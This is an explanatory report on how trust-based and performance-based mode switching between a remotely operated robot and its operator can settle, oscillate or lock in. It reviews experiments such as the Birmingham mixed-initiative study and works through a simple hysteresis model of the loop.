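# Stability, oscillation and hysteresis in the feedback loop between robot autonomy and operator trust

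## What is the loop between a robot's autonomy and its operator's trust?

With many remotely operated robots, a person can either steer with a joypad while watching the camera picture or set a destination and let the navigation software find the route. Robots that allow switching between these modes during a task have *variable autonomy*. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2019) describes them as systems in which a human operator and a robot trade control by switching between levels of autonomy. In some of them, how much the robot does alone depends on how far the operator trusts it, and that trust depends on how the robot performs when it acts alone. Autonomy and trust therefore form a feedback loop, which can settle, swing back and forth between modes, react too late, or stay in one mode after the reason for choosing it has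 gone.

For example, a small wheeled search robot with a camera and a laser scanner might be inside a damaged building while its operator works outside at a laptop. In manual mode (M) she steers it with a joypad. In autonomous mode (A) she clicks a point on a map and the robot drives there, which leaves her free to mark victims on a floor plan or talk to the rescue team. Chiou and colleagues sent a very similar robot round a university building in Birmingham. They also note that after the tsunami of March 2011, workers at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant steered their robots entirely by hand, although the robots had various autonomous capabilities. Chiou and colleagues attribute this to a lack of trust.

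### Trust, reliance, self-confidence and level of autonomy

Trust is the operator's willingness to depend on the robot when the outcome is uncertain. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's review of the psychology of trust, defines it as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals in a situation that is uncertain and leaves them vulnerable. If the search robot could hit a wall without consequence, the operator would not be vulnerable and would have no need to trust it.

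Models of the loop usually treat trust as a number between 0 and 1 that changes with experience. This is a simplification, because an operator can trust a robot's terrain mapping and distrust its path planning, as *Tele-Traversability* (2026) points out in its account of how remotely driven ground robots assess terrain. A single number can't represent this difference, but that matters little when the only decision is whether the robot drives.

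Reliance is a behaviour, namely whether the operator leaves the robot in control. Lee and See distinguish it from trust, which they say guides reliance but doesn't fully determine it. An operator who trusts the search robot may still steer the last three metres by hand because setting a destination would take longer. Another who distrusts it may leave it running because she needs both hands for a radio call. Software that counts how often an operator grabs the joypad therefore measures reliance, and any estimate of trust based on that count is an inference.

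Self-confidence, the operator's belief in her ability to do the task by hand, affects her choice between the modes. Lee and See report that people with high self-confidence and low trust tend to choose manual control. They cite a study of a car navigation aid in which errors reduced trust and use more among drivers in a city they knew well than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. So two operators who each have a trust of 0.6 in the search robot can make opposite choices if their self-confidence differs.

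The level of autonomy, or mode, is how much of the task the robot decides and carries out. It ranges from teleoperation, in which the person controls everything, to full autonomy, and real systems may offer several levels in between. A system with only two modes can produce every kind of behaviour described here.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose the search robot is in autonomous mode and drives thirty metres of clear corridor without touching anything. The operator watches this performance, and her trust rises from 0.6 to 0.7. Because she trusts the robot more, she leaves it in control and sends it through the next office door, where someone has left a box that is not on the map. The robot slows, plans a new path, stalls, and tries again. The operator sees this new performance only because the earlier success kept the robot in autonomous mode. Her trust drops to 0.5, and she picks up the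 joypad.

What happens next depends on what she can learn while driving with the joypad. She steers the robot round the box and on to the next door, but she cannot tell whether the navigation software would have managed that door, because it was not driving.

In Lee and See's account, people mostly form trust by watching the automation work, so they usually have to rely on it before trust can grow. If they do not trust a system, they are unlikely to use it and so gain little information about what it can do. People who rely on a system learn more about what it can do, but they may check on highly trusted automation less often, so their trust can keep growing despite occasional faults that they fail to notice.

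Whether operators can judge automation without relying on it also depends on the kind of automation. A display that highlights possible targets stays in view even when the operator ignores its advice. But an operator can judge an automatic pump controller only while it is running the pump, which Lee and See suggest is one reason trust doesn't fully recover after such a controller improves. Autonomous driving has the same problem, which an interface could reduce by drawing the route the software would have taken while the operator steers.

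Small initial differences in trust can therefore grow large. Of two operators with the same robot, one may trust it just enough to try the autonomous mode, while the other's trust falls just short. The robot does well for the first operator, and her trust climbs. The second drives by hand and sees nothing that could raise her trust, so it stays low or sinks. By the end of the day, the first works entirely in autonomous mode and the second entirely in manual. Lee and See suggest that this mechanism may explain the large differences between people found repeatedly in trust experiments. The explanation is plausible, but their review based it on other researchers' results and did not test it.

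### Who or what changes the mode

The simplest way to close the loop is operator-initiated switching (called "human-initiative" in the literature), in which only the operator can change the mode. Nobody has to measure trust, because it acts through her judgement, along with other factors. Chiou and colleagues, drawing on their earlier experiments, found that operators change mode because they prefer one of the modes, because of the context, or because performance has dropped. The preference may come from trust in the software, for example, or from a wish to be in control.

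Software can also close the loop by continuously estimating the operator's trust from her ratings, her behaviour or sensors such as eye trackers, and changing the mode when the estimate crosses a set value. Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, outline a scheme of this kind for search and rescue, in which the system measures and models trust throughout the mission and acts on the result. For example, it can lower the level of autonomy so that the task demands less trust. Their chapter does not test this proposal. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) fits trust models to data from 51 participants, but leaves feeding a live estimate back to the autonomous system for future work.

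In mixed-initiative switching, either side may change the mode. The operator of the Birmingham robot could switch modes at any time by pressing a button, and a program could also switch them without asking her. The program compared the robot's speed toward its goal with the speed an idealised planner would have reached, smoothed the difference over time, and switched when the shortfall grew large. It used no measure of her trust, which affected the switching only through her own button presses. *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (2021) found that operators' trust in a mixed-initiative robot rose over several sessions, but said the field still had to develop trust models good enough to inform the switching.

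Most of the mode oscillation that researchers have measured comes from systems that react to performance or to the operator's state rather than to trust. These results show how a switching loop can misbehave, but they are only indirect evidence about trust. The newer theory also addresses trust only indirectly. Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, calculate when a change of control is worth the mental load, divided attention and risk it brings. Their model represents the operator by the probability that she will use her power to override. Trust influences that probability, they say, but the model does not include trust itself. Williams, Chapman and Manzie (2024), in *An Event-Triggered Framework for Trust-Mediated Human-Autonomy Interaction*, say that no standard closed-loop model yet covers performance, trust and intervention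 with enough generality, and they propose a framework to do so.

### Reinforcing and opposing feedback

Feedback means that the result of a process influences the process itself. Reinforcing feedback, which engineers call positive, pushes the loop further in the direction it is already moving, while opposing, or negative, feedback pushes it back. Positive and negative do not mean good and bad here, since reinforcing feedback is welcome when it moves the loop toward the better mode.

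Under the usual rule, more trust brings more autonomy. In a building with clear corridors, the search robot drives well, the operator's trust rises, the autonomous mode stays on, and further good driving raises trust again. This reinforcing feedback also works downward, as when an operator never tries the autonomous mode and so never sees it drive well.

The same robot and rule can produce opposing feedback in a different building. In a row of cluttered offices, the robot drives badly on its own, so the operator's trust falls and she takes over. Suppose her trust recovers while she steers, perhaps because the screen shows the software's proposed route and it keeps matching her own. She returns to the autonomous mode, and the robot stalls at the next doorway. The feedback is opposing because each mode moves her trust toward the level at which she switches to the other.

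Some designs reverse the usual rule and give control to the human when trust is high. *Trust-based Multi-Robot Symbolic Motion Planning with a Human-in-the-Loop* (Wang, Humphrey and colleagues, 2018) does this so that a person can plan shorter, riskier routes for a robot that has shown it can follow them. Reversing the rule also reverses the feedback. Good autonomous driving raises trust and so ends the autonomous mode, which it would reinforce under the usual rule, while poor autonomous driving lowers trust and keeps the robot autonomous. To predict how a system with "trust-based switching" will behave, one therefore has to know which mode high trust leads to.

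### Chattering, cycling, overshoot and lock-in

In the simplest switching rule, a program grants the search robot autonomy whenever the trust estimate is above a threshold θ, here 0.6, and withdraws it whenever the estimate is below θ.

Chattering is switching between modes as fast as the program can sample, with no benefit to the task. For example, a robot stands in a doorway while its operator's trust is steady at about 0.6. The program checks its estimate of that trust ten times a second, but noise makes the estimate read 0.59, 0.61, 0.60, 0.62. The mode light flickers, the joypad stops and starts working several times a second, and the robot twitches on the spot.

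Cycling is slower and more regular. Along the row of cluttered offices, the robot drives itself for a minute, stalls and returns control to the operator. It regains her trust over the next minute and takes over again. This repeats until the offices end, and better sensors would not stop it, because the estimate is correct every time.

Overshoot occurs when trust or autonomy passes the level that the robot's performance warrants before turning back. For example, dust blinds the laser scanner and the robot clips a door frame twice. The air soon clears, but the trust estimate lags events by half a minute, so it keeps falling and ends far below the level that the robot's current driving warrants. People's trust also lags, a property known as inertia. Lee and See warn that trust which follows a machine's abilities only over the long term acts like a time delay and makes reliance unstable.

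Lock-in means that the loop stays in one mode although the other would now work better. Early in the mission the robot gets stuck on the box, and the operator switches to manual. A colleague adds the box to the map, which fixes the problem, but the operator steers by hand for the remaining two hours because her screen doesn't show the improvement. Lock-in to manual mode is the disuse trap, after the term *disuse* for rejecting what automation could do. Lee and See mention paper mill operators who refused automated controllers and so undermined the controllers' potential benefits. Lock-in can also keep a robot in autonomous mode when a person should take over.

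Needless switching distracts the operator from the search and can transfer control at a bad moment. Chiou and colleagues describe an operator backing out of a corner. In that situation, software that measured only progress toward the goal would take over mid-manoeuvre and might cause a collision. Lock-in in manual mode wastes time and effort, because a tired person does work that good automation could do.

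### Bands and waiting times

Household thermostats use the standard remedy for chattering. If a heater switched on below 20 degrees and off above 20, slight draughts near the sensor would make it switch on and off repeatedly. The thermostat instead switches the heater on at 19 and off at 21, and leaves it as it is in between. This gap is called a hysteresis band, because *hysteresis* means that a system's state depends on its history as well as on present conditions. At 20 degrees, for example, the heater is on if the room has been warming and off if it has been cooling.

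The search robot can have the same arrangement. With a half-width *h* of 0.1 around the threshold, the program grants autonomy when estimated trust rises above θ + *h*, or 0.7, and withdraws it when the estimate falls below θ − *h*, or 0.5. Readings that vary between 0.59 and 0.62 no longer switch autonomy on or off. Lee and See also use "hysteresis" for a delayed response in people's trust that depends on whether the machine's ability is improving or declining. A real loop may contain both the designer's hysteresis and the operator's.

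A thermostat with a band still turns the heater on and off all winter, because heating the room and letting it cool are opposing feedback. The band only makes each swing longer. Among the cluttered offices, the robot would also keep cycling, but more slowly. Where the feedback is reinforcing, a band can do harm, because the estimate must now reach 0.7 instead of 0.6 for the robot to leave manual mode. If the operator sees no autonomous driving, the estimate may never reach that level.

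The other common device is a minimum dwell time, which requires the system to stay in each new mode for a set period before switching again. A looser version, the average dwell time, limits how often switches occur over a long period but allows an occasional two in quick succession. The Birmingham robot effectively had a minimum dwell time, because its program restarted its error measurement after every mode change and could not switch for a couple of seconds, though the operator could. The operator and the program still kept taking control from each other, and Chiou and colleagues concluded that the conflict ran on a longer time scale, perhaps several seconds. A longer wait would have covered that time scale, but it would also have left a struggling operator without the program's help for longer.

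## Have modes been seen switching back and forth in experiments?

Researchers have measured modes switching back and forth, but in systems where something other than a trust estimate triggered the change. The triggers were a robot's progress toward its goal, the electrical activity of the operator's brain, the operator's own judgement, and in one case a clock. The most complete record comes from the Birmingham robot, whose operators and switching program repeatedly took control from each other.

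### Switching on performance

Chiou and colleagues built two versions of the switching program, and the first never got beyond a pilot test. It relied on a route planner that knew the map of the building but none of the unexpected obstacles in it. The planner calculated how fast the robot should be moving along the best path, and the program subtracted the robot's actual speed. This difference, *e*, jumps about from one reading to the next, so the program smoothed it with an exponential moving average, in which older readings count for less and less:

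*E*ₜ = α*e*ₜ + (1 − α)*E*ₜ₋₁

Each new reading supplied 6% of the smoothed error *E* (α = 0.06), and the previous average supplied the other 94%. When *E* passed 0.07 metres per second, the program switched modes, whoever was driving. Limits on the robot's acceleration kept the error from exceeding 0.1 metres per second, the value that a stalled robot would produce. If the smoothed error starts at zero and the robot then stalls, *E* reaches 0.1 × (1 − 0.94ⁿ) after *n* readings, so the program would switch modes at the 20th reading. With a steady error of 0.08 metres per second, it would switch at the 34th.

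Chiou and colleagues chose these two settings to imitate the operators in an earlier experiment, where only the operators could change the mode. They replayed the robot's recorded motion from that experiment through the program with many pairs of settings. They kept the pair whose proposed changes came closest in time to the operators' real ones, with a penalty for every proposal that matched no operator change.

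In the pilot, which had few participants, the program changed the mode so often that Chiou and colleagues judged it intrusive and impractical, which they put down to oversensitivity. The tuning method may have hidden the problem, because a change proposed during a replay has no effect on what the robot does next. In live use, each change alters the speed that the program measures next, so a recording can't reveal an oscillation that the program itself would cause. The rule also treated a large error by the current driver as a reason to switch, even though the other driver might do no better. At a doorway where neither can make progress, such a rule switches control back and forth.

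The replacement used fuzzy logic, in which a value can belong partly to several categories at once. It classed the error as small, medium or large, and the robot's speed as forward, zero or reverse. The program changed the mode only when the error was large and the robot was not reversing, on the assumption that a driver who reverses is trying to get out of trouble. On the published curves, an error counts as more large than medium above about 0.074 metres per second, so for a robot moving forward the new rule was close to the old one with a slightly higher threshold. The exception for reversing may have been the more important change, though Chiou and colleagues did not test the two separately.

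They first tried the new program in simulation. Sixteen people drove a simulated robot through an arena of 11 by 13.5 metres and back again. Twice in each trial, artificial noise in the laser scanner made the autonomous driving worse. The operator also had to work through a series of cards twice in each trial, saying whether the two three-dimensional objects on each card were identical or mirror images. Each person drove once under mixed initiative and once under robot initiative, in which only the software could change the mode. The comparison with operator initiative used trials that the same people had completed seven months earlier.

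The second experiment used the same program on a real robot in part of a university building. Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the simulation, sent the robot through a corridor and several search areas to look for hazard signs and for stuffed animals that stood for victims. An unmapped box narrowed one doorway, shiny surfaces confused the laser scanner, and a weak WiFi signal in one office delayed the operator's commands. Whenever the robot left a search area, the operator had to mark her findings on a paper floor plan. Everyone completed one trial with the joypad alone, one under operator initiative and one under mixed initiative.

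| Experiment | Who could change the mode | Changes per trial | Changes by the software | Time to finish | Average time between changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 16 people | Operator | 10.4 | none | 418.5 s | 40 s |
| Simulation, 16 people | Operator or software | 13.6 | 1.3 | 374.2 s | 28 s |
| Simulation, 16 people | Software | 3.13 | 3.13 | 392.3 s | 125 s |
| Real robot, 12 people | Operator | 9.08 | none | 327.9 s | 36 s |
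| Real robot, 12 people | Operator or software | 15.08 | 3.42 | 349.5 s | 23 s |

The last column is the time to finish divided by the number of changes. None of these averages is close to chattering, which would mean several changes a second. They could still hide bursts, because Chiou and colleagues published totals rather than the times of individual changes.

### Switching that operators prefer

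Much of the switching in the simulation seems to have come from the operators' personal style. Each trial contained four difficult stretches, so at most four mode changes would have been enough to keep the robot away from the impaired driver. The software made about three changes when it alone could switch, while the operators made more than ten when they alone could. Under mixed initiative, the operators made about 12 of the 13.6 changes.

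The number of mode switches varied widely between operators, with a mean of 10.4 and a standard deviation of 8.64 under operator initiative. Those who had switched often seven months earlier also switched often under mixed initiative (the correlation between the two counts was .849). Chiou and colleagues took this as evidence that operators switch modes partly because of personality, and that some of their switches are redundant.

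Redundant changes did no measurable damage in this experiment. The number of changes did not correlate with how well people drove or how fast they completed the card task. Mixed initiative produced over four times as many changes as robot initiative and still got the robot back about 18 seconds sooner. It may have taken more effort, since people rated the workload at 33.2 under mixed initiative and 28.9 under robot initiative, on a standard questionnaire where higher means more demanding. They rated the workload highest under operator initiative, at 43.6. That last comparison is uncertain because everyone knew the course by the later trials, and Chiou and colleagues acknowledge that learning may have helped.

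A high number of mode changes can't by itself show that something is wrong with the feedback loop. An operator who drives around every corner by hand and returns control to the software on every straight will switch modes often, and may like working that way.

### The conflict for control

On the real robot, the extra changes had a different source. Mixed initiative raised the number of mode changes from 9.08 to 15.08, a statistically significant increase. The software made 3.42 changes per trial, more than two and a half times as many as in simulation. The program was the same, but the operators now had reasons to leave the planned route.

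For example, the operator has told the robot to go to the centre of an office. Once there, she steers closer to a hazard sign to read it or see it in better light. The program still has the old goal, so it treats her detour as a lack of progress and switches to autonomous mode. She hasn't finished looking, so she presses the button to take back control. The same thing happened to operators who were struggling to get past the box in the doorway. Chiou and colleagues call this a conflict for control, and they consider it the main reason that mixed initiative did worse on the real robot than in simulation. Operator initiative was significantly faster than the joypad alone, which took 366.3 seconds, but mixed initiative could not be distinguished from either.

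The numbers are consistent with this account but don't prove it. Operators made about 11.7 changes under mixed initiative, 2.6 more than under operator initiative. If they had reversed most of the software's 3.42 changes and otherwise behaved as before, the increase would be about that size. Chiou and colleagues don't report how many of the software's changes the operators reversed, or how quickly, though that would be better evidence. They do report that the number of changes a person made under operator initiative no longer predicted the number under mixed initiative, and they take this as a further sign that the extra changes came from the conflict. This is weak support, because the correlation was .472, and with twelve people that is compatible with anything from slightly below zero to above .8.

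They also found that the more changes the software made, the longer the operator took to finish (r = .681). The total number of changes in the same trials showed no such relation. This fits the idea that the software's changes slowed operators down and the operators' own changes did not, but Chiou and colleagues suggest that the software may have stepped in more often for people who were already doing badly. It is also possible that operators who stopped to inspect every sign took longer and triggered the software more often, or that longer trials left more time for changes of any kind. The estimate is also imprecise, since with twelve people a 95% interval for the correlation runs from about .18 to .90.

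The program's minimum dwell time of a couple of seconds did not stop the conflict. After the operator took the robot back, the program waited and then started a new average, but she was still beside the hazard sign, so the error built up and the program took over again. A waiting time can break this cycle only if it lasts longer than the manoeuvre.

More smoothing would not have helped much either, because smoothing removes noise and the measurement was correct. The robot was making no progress toward the goal stored in the program, but the program did not have the operator's new goal. A later switcher, described in *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* (Panagopoulos, 2022), uses information about the operator's state and intent. In a simulated disaster scenario, it had fewer conflicts for control and fewer collisions than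 the Birmingham program.

The simulation did not reveal the conflict because its narrow task gave operators no reason to deviate from it. Success in simulation was therefore weak evidence of how the same program would behave once people could change their minds, and the same caution applies to any switching rule tested only on a fixed course.

### Does practice reduce the switching?

The Birmingham group then studied repeated use of the system. Twenty people drove a simulated robot over the same course five times, ten of them under operator initiative and ten under mixed initiative. Before the first trial, everyone trained for 20 to 25 minutes and had to pass a driving test.

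Chiou, Talha and Stolkin (2019), in *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems*, report that mode changes under mixed initiative fell from 6.0 in the first trial to 3.7 in the fifth. The fall was significant only on a one-tailed test, which counts evidence in the predicted direction alone. Changes made by the software fell from 1.3 to 0.6, which could be chance. They suggest that people were learning to rely on the software. But changes under operator initiative also fell, from 4.7 to 3.0. That drop was not significant, but it was proportionally almost the same (36% against 38%). Growing familiarity with the course or the controls would explain the fall in both conditions.

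An experienced experimenter also drove the course. He finished faster than the participants did even in their fifth trial, and he changed the mode five times under mixed initiative, more often than they did by then. The program made no changes during his run. So good operators do not necessarily switch less, and practised participants may still have been switching too little.

The same twenty people answered questions about trust after every trial. Their trust rose only slightly under mixed initiative, from 4.6 to 4.9 on a five-point scale, which left hardly any room for a further rise. *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* found no correlation between the trust ratings and the number of mode changes. However, people who felt that they and the robot understood each other's intentions made fewer mode changes themselves (ρ = −.66) and finished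 sooner (ρ = −.72).

The experiment does not establish that feeling understood by the robot stabilizes the loop and that trust does not. With ten people per group and nearly everyone rating their trust close to the maximum, it had little chance of detecting an effect of trust. The questionnaire also did not separate trust in the robot's driving from trust in the program that changed the mode, and an operator might trust one but not the other. Finally, the correlation with understanding may run the opposite way, since operators whose runs happened to go smoothly had good reason to say afterwards that the robot understood them.

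### Switching on brain signals

In another group of experiments, researchers expected oscillation. They used the electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp. Alertness often goes with more power in the signal's beta frequency band (13 to 22 hertz), and low attention with more power in its theta band (4 to 8 hertz), which is unrelated to the threshold θ. The alpha band lies between them. Dividing beta power by the sum of alpha and theta power gives an index of how engaged a person is.

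Pope, Bogart and Bartolome connected such an index to a computer task where a person uses a joystick to keep a drifting cursor on a target. Freeman (1995) describes their system in *Functional Relationships Among Monitoring Performance* and then repeats the experiment. Under negative feedback, the task became automatic when the index rose and manual when it fell. Positive feedback reversed this rule.

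Negative feedback should make the mode alternate. While the person tracks the cursor by hand, her engagement rises and the computer takes over. Her engagement then falls because she only has to watch, and the computer hands the task back. The same opposing feedback makes the search robot cycle along a row of cluttered offices. Under positive feedback, a person who becomes engaged keeps the joystick, and one whose engagement falls is left watching. Pope, Bogart and Bartolome predicted more alternation under negative feedback, and longer episodes of more variable length under positive feedback, and found both in a study with only six participants.

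Freeman had 36 participants and assigned twelve to each of three versions of the index. Each participant completed three 16-minute trials, in which the kind of feedback changed every four minutes and the computer updated the index every two seconds. With beta/(alpha + theta), negative feedback produced more mode changes than positive feedback in all three trials. With beta/alpha and 1/alpha, the pattern was inconsistent, with a slight tendency toward more changes under positive feedback.

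This difference between the indices illustrates that opposing feedback can drive an oscillation only if the measured quantity responds to the mode. If an index doesn't track engagement, handing over the joystick does not bring the index back, and the loop is broken even though the computer keeps switching modes. Similarly, if a trust estimate barely responds to what the robot does, changing the mode won't bring it back across the threshold, whatever the operator feels.

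The rule also encouraged switching because it depended on whether the index was rising or falling, not on its level, so any reversal of direction, however small, could switch the mode. Freeman recommended trying absolute levels instead, along with different averaging periods and a minimum size of change. *Evaluation of an adaptive automation system using three EEG indices* (Freeman, 1999) reported two later experiments, and the second switched modes according to whether the index was above or below a baseline.

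More switching did not come with worse performance. In the 1995 experiment, the average tracking error was 11.07 under negative feedback and 12.03 under positive feedback, where lower is better. The improvement of about 8% was statistically significant, though Freeman calls it small. Technical problems limited the data to 18 people, and they cover only the periods when people were steering by hand. The advantage did not depend significantly on which index was used, although only one index had produced more switching under negative feedback. Frequent switching is therefore unlikely to be the whole reason for the better tracking. Negative feedback may have helped by giving people the joystick just as their attention was starting to drop.

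The benefit of such systems may depend on the person's workload. Prinzel, Pope and Freeman (2001) cite an earlier finding that reallocating tasks between person and machine improved performance only when workload was very low or very high, and worsened it at moderate workloads.

### Alternation on a fixed schedule

Scallen, Hancock and Duley (1995) described the same loop in aircraft automation. In *Pilot performance and preference for short cycles of automation*, they imagined a fast aircraft whose computer takes over a task when the pilot is overloaded. The aircraft responds so quickly that the situation settles within moments, and the computer returns control. The effort of taking over again overloads the pilot, and the computer steps back in. They feared that this could become an uncontrollable oscillation, or that pilots would find the interruptions so distracting that they would turn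 the automation off.

They switched modes on a fixed schedule instead of building such a loop, so they could study how rapid switching affects people when neither their performance nor their state causes it. Six experienced pilots in a simulated cockpit tracked a moving cursor, managed fuel tanks and watched for warning lights. The tracking task alternated between manual and automatic every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, at three levels of difficulty, and each of the nine combinations lasted five minutes. In 10% of the automatic periods, the automation failed and returned the task to the pilot early, to make sure that pilots kept monitoring it.

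The pilots tracked best when the task alternated every 15 seconds, significantly better than with 60-second periods. The other two tasks showed no effect of the schedule. The pilots also reported more time pressure and mental effort with the shortest periods, though these differences fell just short of significance (p = .06 and .08). Three of the five pilots who completed the final questionnaire said they couldn't track at their best immediately after taking over.

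Scallen and colleagues then looked only at the first 15 seconds after each return to manual control, and the advantage of short periods disappeared. They concluded that tracking had worsened gradually during the longer manual periods, so rapid alternation looked good mainly because it kept those periods short. They write in their abstract that excessively short cycles are disruptive, but their measurements don't fully support this. The pilots called the changes moderately distracting, but the shortest cycle tested gave the best tracking.

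A change every 15 seconds is more frequent than the Birmingham robot's average of one every 23 seconds. The pilots coped, with some effort, but their switches followed a regular schedule, came with a change in the display, and were not contested by anyone. The Birmingham operators lost control at moments they hadn't chosen, while they were trying to do something. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but whether a change interrupts or undoes what the operator is doing seems a better guide to harm than how often changes happen.

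Five-minute trials also provide little evidence about a full working day. According to *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), the drawbacks of handing a task over make this kind of cycling a problematic long-term strategy. Scallen and colleagues themselves recommended a minimum time between handovers, which is the same as a minimum dwell time. Later work with the Birmingham robot showed that a short dwell time can fail.

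### Switching on trust

None of these experiments used a trust estimate to change the mode. The Birmingham program switched modes according to the robot's progress, Freeman's computer according to engagement, and Scallen and colleagues' simulator according to a clock. Scallen and colleagues had argued that perceived workload should be one of the triggers, but their experiment did not test it. No experiment found for this report showed a trust estimate making the modes oscillate.

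An experiment showing modes switching back and forth may still exist, because the Birmingham group's literature survey, published with their trust ratings, covered only part of the field. The survey found two studies of trust in robots with control similar to operator initiative. In one of them, an experiment by Desai and colleagues, operators were slow to return to a mode they had abandoned. The survey found no trust studies in which the robot's software could also change the mode. Without an experiment that runs this loop and counts the mode changes, there is no experimental evidence of either stability or oscillation.

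Trust did enter the measured loops in one way, through the operator's decision to press the button. Chiou and colleagues did not measure trust in the Birmingham experiment, but participants' comments suggest that distrust of the program may not explain why some people kept taking the robot back. Many said that they generally trusted the program because some of its changes had made sense, but that it was intrusive at times and kept them from driving freely.

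## When does the loop settle, cycle or lock in?

We have no measurements of a loop that switches autonomy based on trust, but a small model can at least show which behaviours are possible and what each requires. The model below is an illustration made for this report, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic rather than taken from an experiment.

### One trust, two modes

Let T be the operator's trust in the search robot. While the robot drives itself, T drifts toward a level p_A, quickly at first and then more slowly. While she steers by hand, T drifts toward another level, p_M, in the same way. The time constants τ_A and τ_M are the times T takes to cover about 63% of the distance to p_A and p_M, respectively.

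In autonomous mode: dT/dt = (p_A − T)/τ_A

In manual mode: dT/dt = (p_M − T)/τ_M

A program changes the mode by the same hysteresis band θ ± h as before, but it knows T exactly and without delay.

p_A is the trust she would end up with if she watched the robot drive in this building for a very long time. It is high in clear corridors and low in cluttered offices. p_M is harder to interpret, because the software isn't driving. It may be high if the screen keeps showing sensible proposed routes, or close to the belief she arrived with. Taking over may itself lower trust. *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (2024) fitted a model to people supervising a robot arm, in which successes raised trust, while failures and the person's own interruptions lowered it. But people may interrupt because they have just seen something worrying, so the interruption need not be the cause of the drop.

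There is some support for representing trust as a single number. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* compared a model that predicts the next value of trust from the current one with a model that also uses the previous value, and the two made much the same predictions for all 51 participants. If each model step lasts one second, the coefficients for the three groups of participants imply time constants between about half a minute and eight minutes.

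### Four outcomes

While the robot is driving itself, trust moves toward p_A and never passes it. If p_A is at least θ − h, trust can't fall below the point at which the program withdraws autonomy, so the autonomous mode sustains itself. Likewise, the manual mode sustains itself if p_M is at most θ + h. Each condition can hold or fail, which gives four combinations.

| | Manual mode sustains itself (p_M ≤ θ + h) | Manual mode does not (p_M > θ + h) |
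|---|---|---|
| **Autonomous mode sustains itself (p_A ≥ θ − h)** | History decides, and lock-in is possible | The loop settles in autonomous mode |
| **Autonomous mode does not (p_A < θ − h)** | The loop settles in manual mode | The loop cycles |

If θ is 0.5 and h is 0.1, the program withdraws autonomy when trust is below 0.4 and grants it when trust is above 0.6. In a building with clear corridors, p_A might be 0.8. If the screen shows the software's route and it usually matches the operator's, p_M might be 0.7. With these values, only the autonomous mode sustains itself. If τ_M is 10 minutes, an operator who starts in manual mode with a trust of 0.4 reaches 0.6 after about 11 minutes, and the robot then drives for the rest of the mission.

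In cluttered offices, with nothing on the screen to restore the operator's trust, the levels might be p_A = 0.3 and p_M = 0.5. She lets the robot try, it stalls, and she steers from then on. This is the right outcome if the robot can't manage the offices. But the model includes trust and not performance, so an operator who misjudges a capable robot also settles in manual mode.

The loop cycles if p_A is 0.3 and p_M is 0.8, because neither mode sustains itself. Cycling therefore requires p_M to exceed p_A by more than 2h. This is the opposing feedback that made the search robot alternate, stated precisely. The robot itself can also produce this feedback. *Towards Trust-Aware Human-Automation Interaction*, by Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass, describes a model of underwater robots whose performance declines while nobody is steering them and improves under manual control. Estimated trust determines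 who has control. If high trust gives control to the robot, each mode moves trust toward the point where control switches, and a strong enough effect would produce a cycle.

When both modes sustain themselves, the outcome depends on the current mode as well as the levels. With p_A = 0.8 and p_M = 0.4, two operators with the same robot and the same trust of 0.5 will diverge if one is in autonomous mode and the other in manual.

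### How long a cycle lasts

Trust that starts at T₀ and drifts toward a level p follows the curve T(t) = p + (T₀ − p)e^(−t/τ). Solving this for the time it takes to reach a value T₁ gives t = τ ln[(T₀ − p)/(T₁ − p)]. In a steady cycle, trust falls from θ + h to θ − h while the robot drives, then climbs back to θ + h while the operator steers. Adding the two times gives the length of the cycle:

τ_A ln[(θ + h − p_A)/(θ − h − p_A)] + τ_M ln[(p_M − θ + h)/(p_M − θ − h)]

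In the cluttered offices, where p_A = 0.3, p_M = 0.8, τ_A = 2 minutes and τ_M = 10 minutes, the autonomous part of the cycle lasts 2 ln 3, or 2.2 minutes, and the manual part lasts 10 ln 2, or 6.9 minutes. The cycle takes about 9.1 minutes, and the robot drives for roughly a quarter of it. Trust never reaches 0.3 or 0.8 because the program changes the mode first. Trust is recovering for most of the cycle, so helping the operator regain it faster would shorten the cycle and increase the number of handovers per hour.

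Narrowing the band shortens both parts.

| Half-width h | Robot drives | Operator steers | Whole cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 3.9 min | 11.0 min | 14.9 min |
| 0.10 | 2.2 min | 6.9 min | 9.1 min |
| 0.05 | 1.0 min | 3.4 min | 4.4 min |
| 0.01 | 12 s | 40 s | 52 s |
| 0.001 | 1.2 s | 4 s | 5.2 s |

For small h, the cycle length is close to 2h[τ_A/(θ − p_A) + τ_M/(p_M − θ)], so it shrinks to zero with the band. With no band, only the sampling rate limits the switching. A program that checks trust ten times a second would complete a cycle in about half a second. This is chattering, and it occurs even though the model has no noise. Control engineers call infinitely many switches in a finite time *Zeno behaviour*. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* ruled it out by imposing a minimum wait on its participants' changes to a robot formation.

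With these numbers, the robot drives 23% of the time on average during chattering, which holds trust almost still at 0.5. The rapid switching in effect gives the robot a fixed share of the driving, but it is uncomfortable for the operator.

Widening the band lengthens the cycle and eventually eliminates it. At h = 0.2 the lower edge reaches 0.3, the autonomous mode sustains itself, and the switching stops. The robot then permanently controls a task it does badly while the operator's trust sinks toward 0.3, so a lack of mode changes does not show that the loop is working well.

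### Lock-in after a temporary fault

In the earlier example, p_A = 0.8, p_M = 0.4 and the band runs from 0.4 to 0.6. The robot is driving and the operator's trust is 0.8 when dust blinds the laser scanner, lowering p_A to 0.2 until the dust clears. Trust falls with a time constant of 2 minutes and reaches 0.4 after 2 ln 3, or about 2.2 minutes. If the dust clears after two minutes, trust has dropped only to 0.42, so the robot keeps control and trust climbs back to 0.8. If the dust clears after three minutes, the operator has already taken over. Her trust then stays at 0.4, below the 0.6 needed to return control to the robot, so she drives for the rest of the mission.

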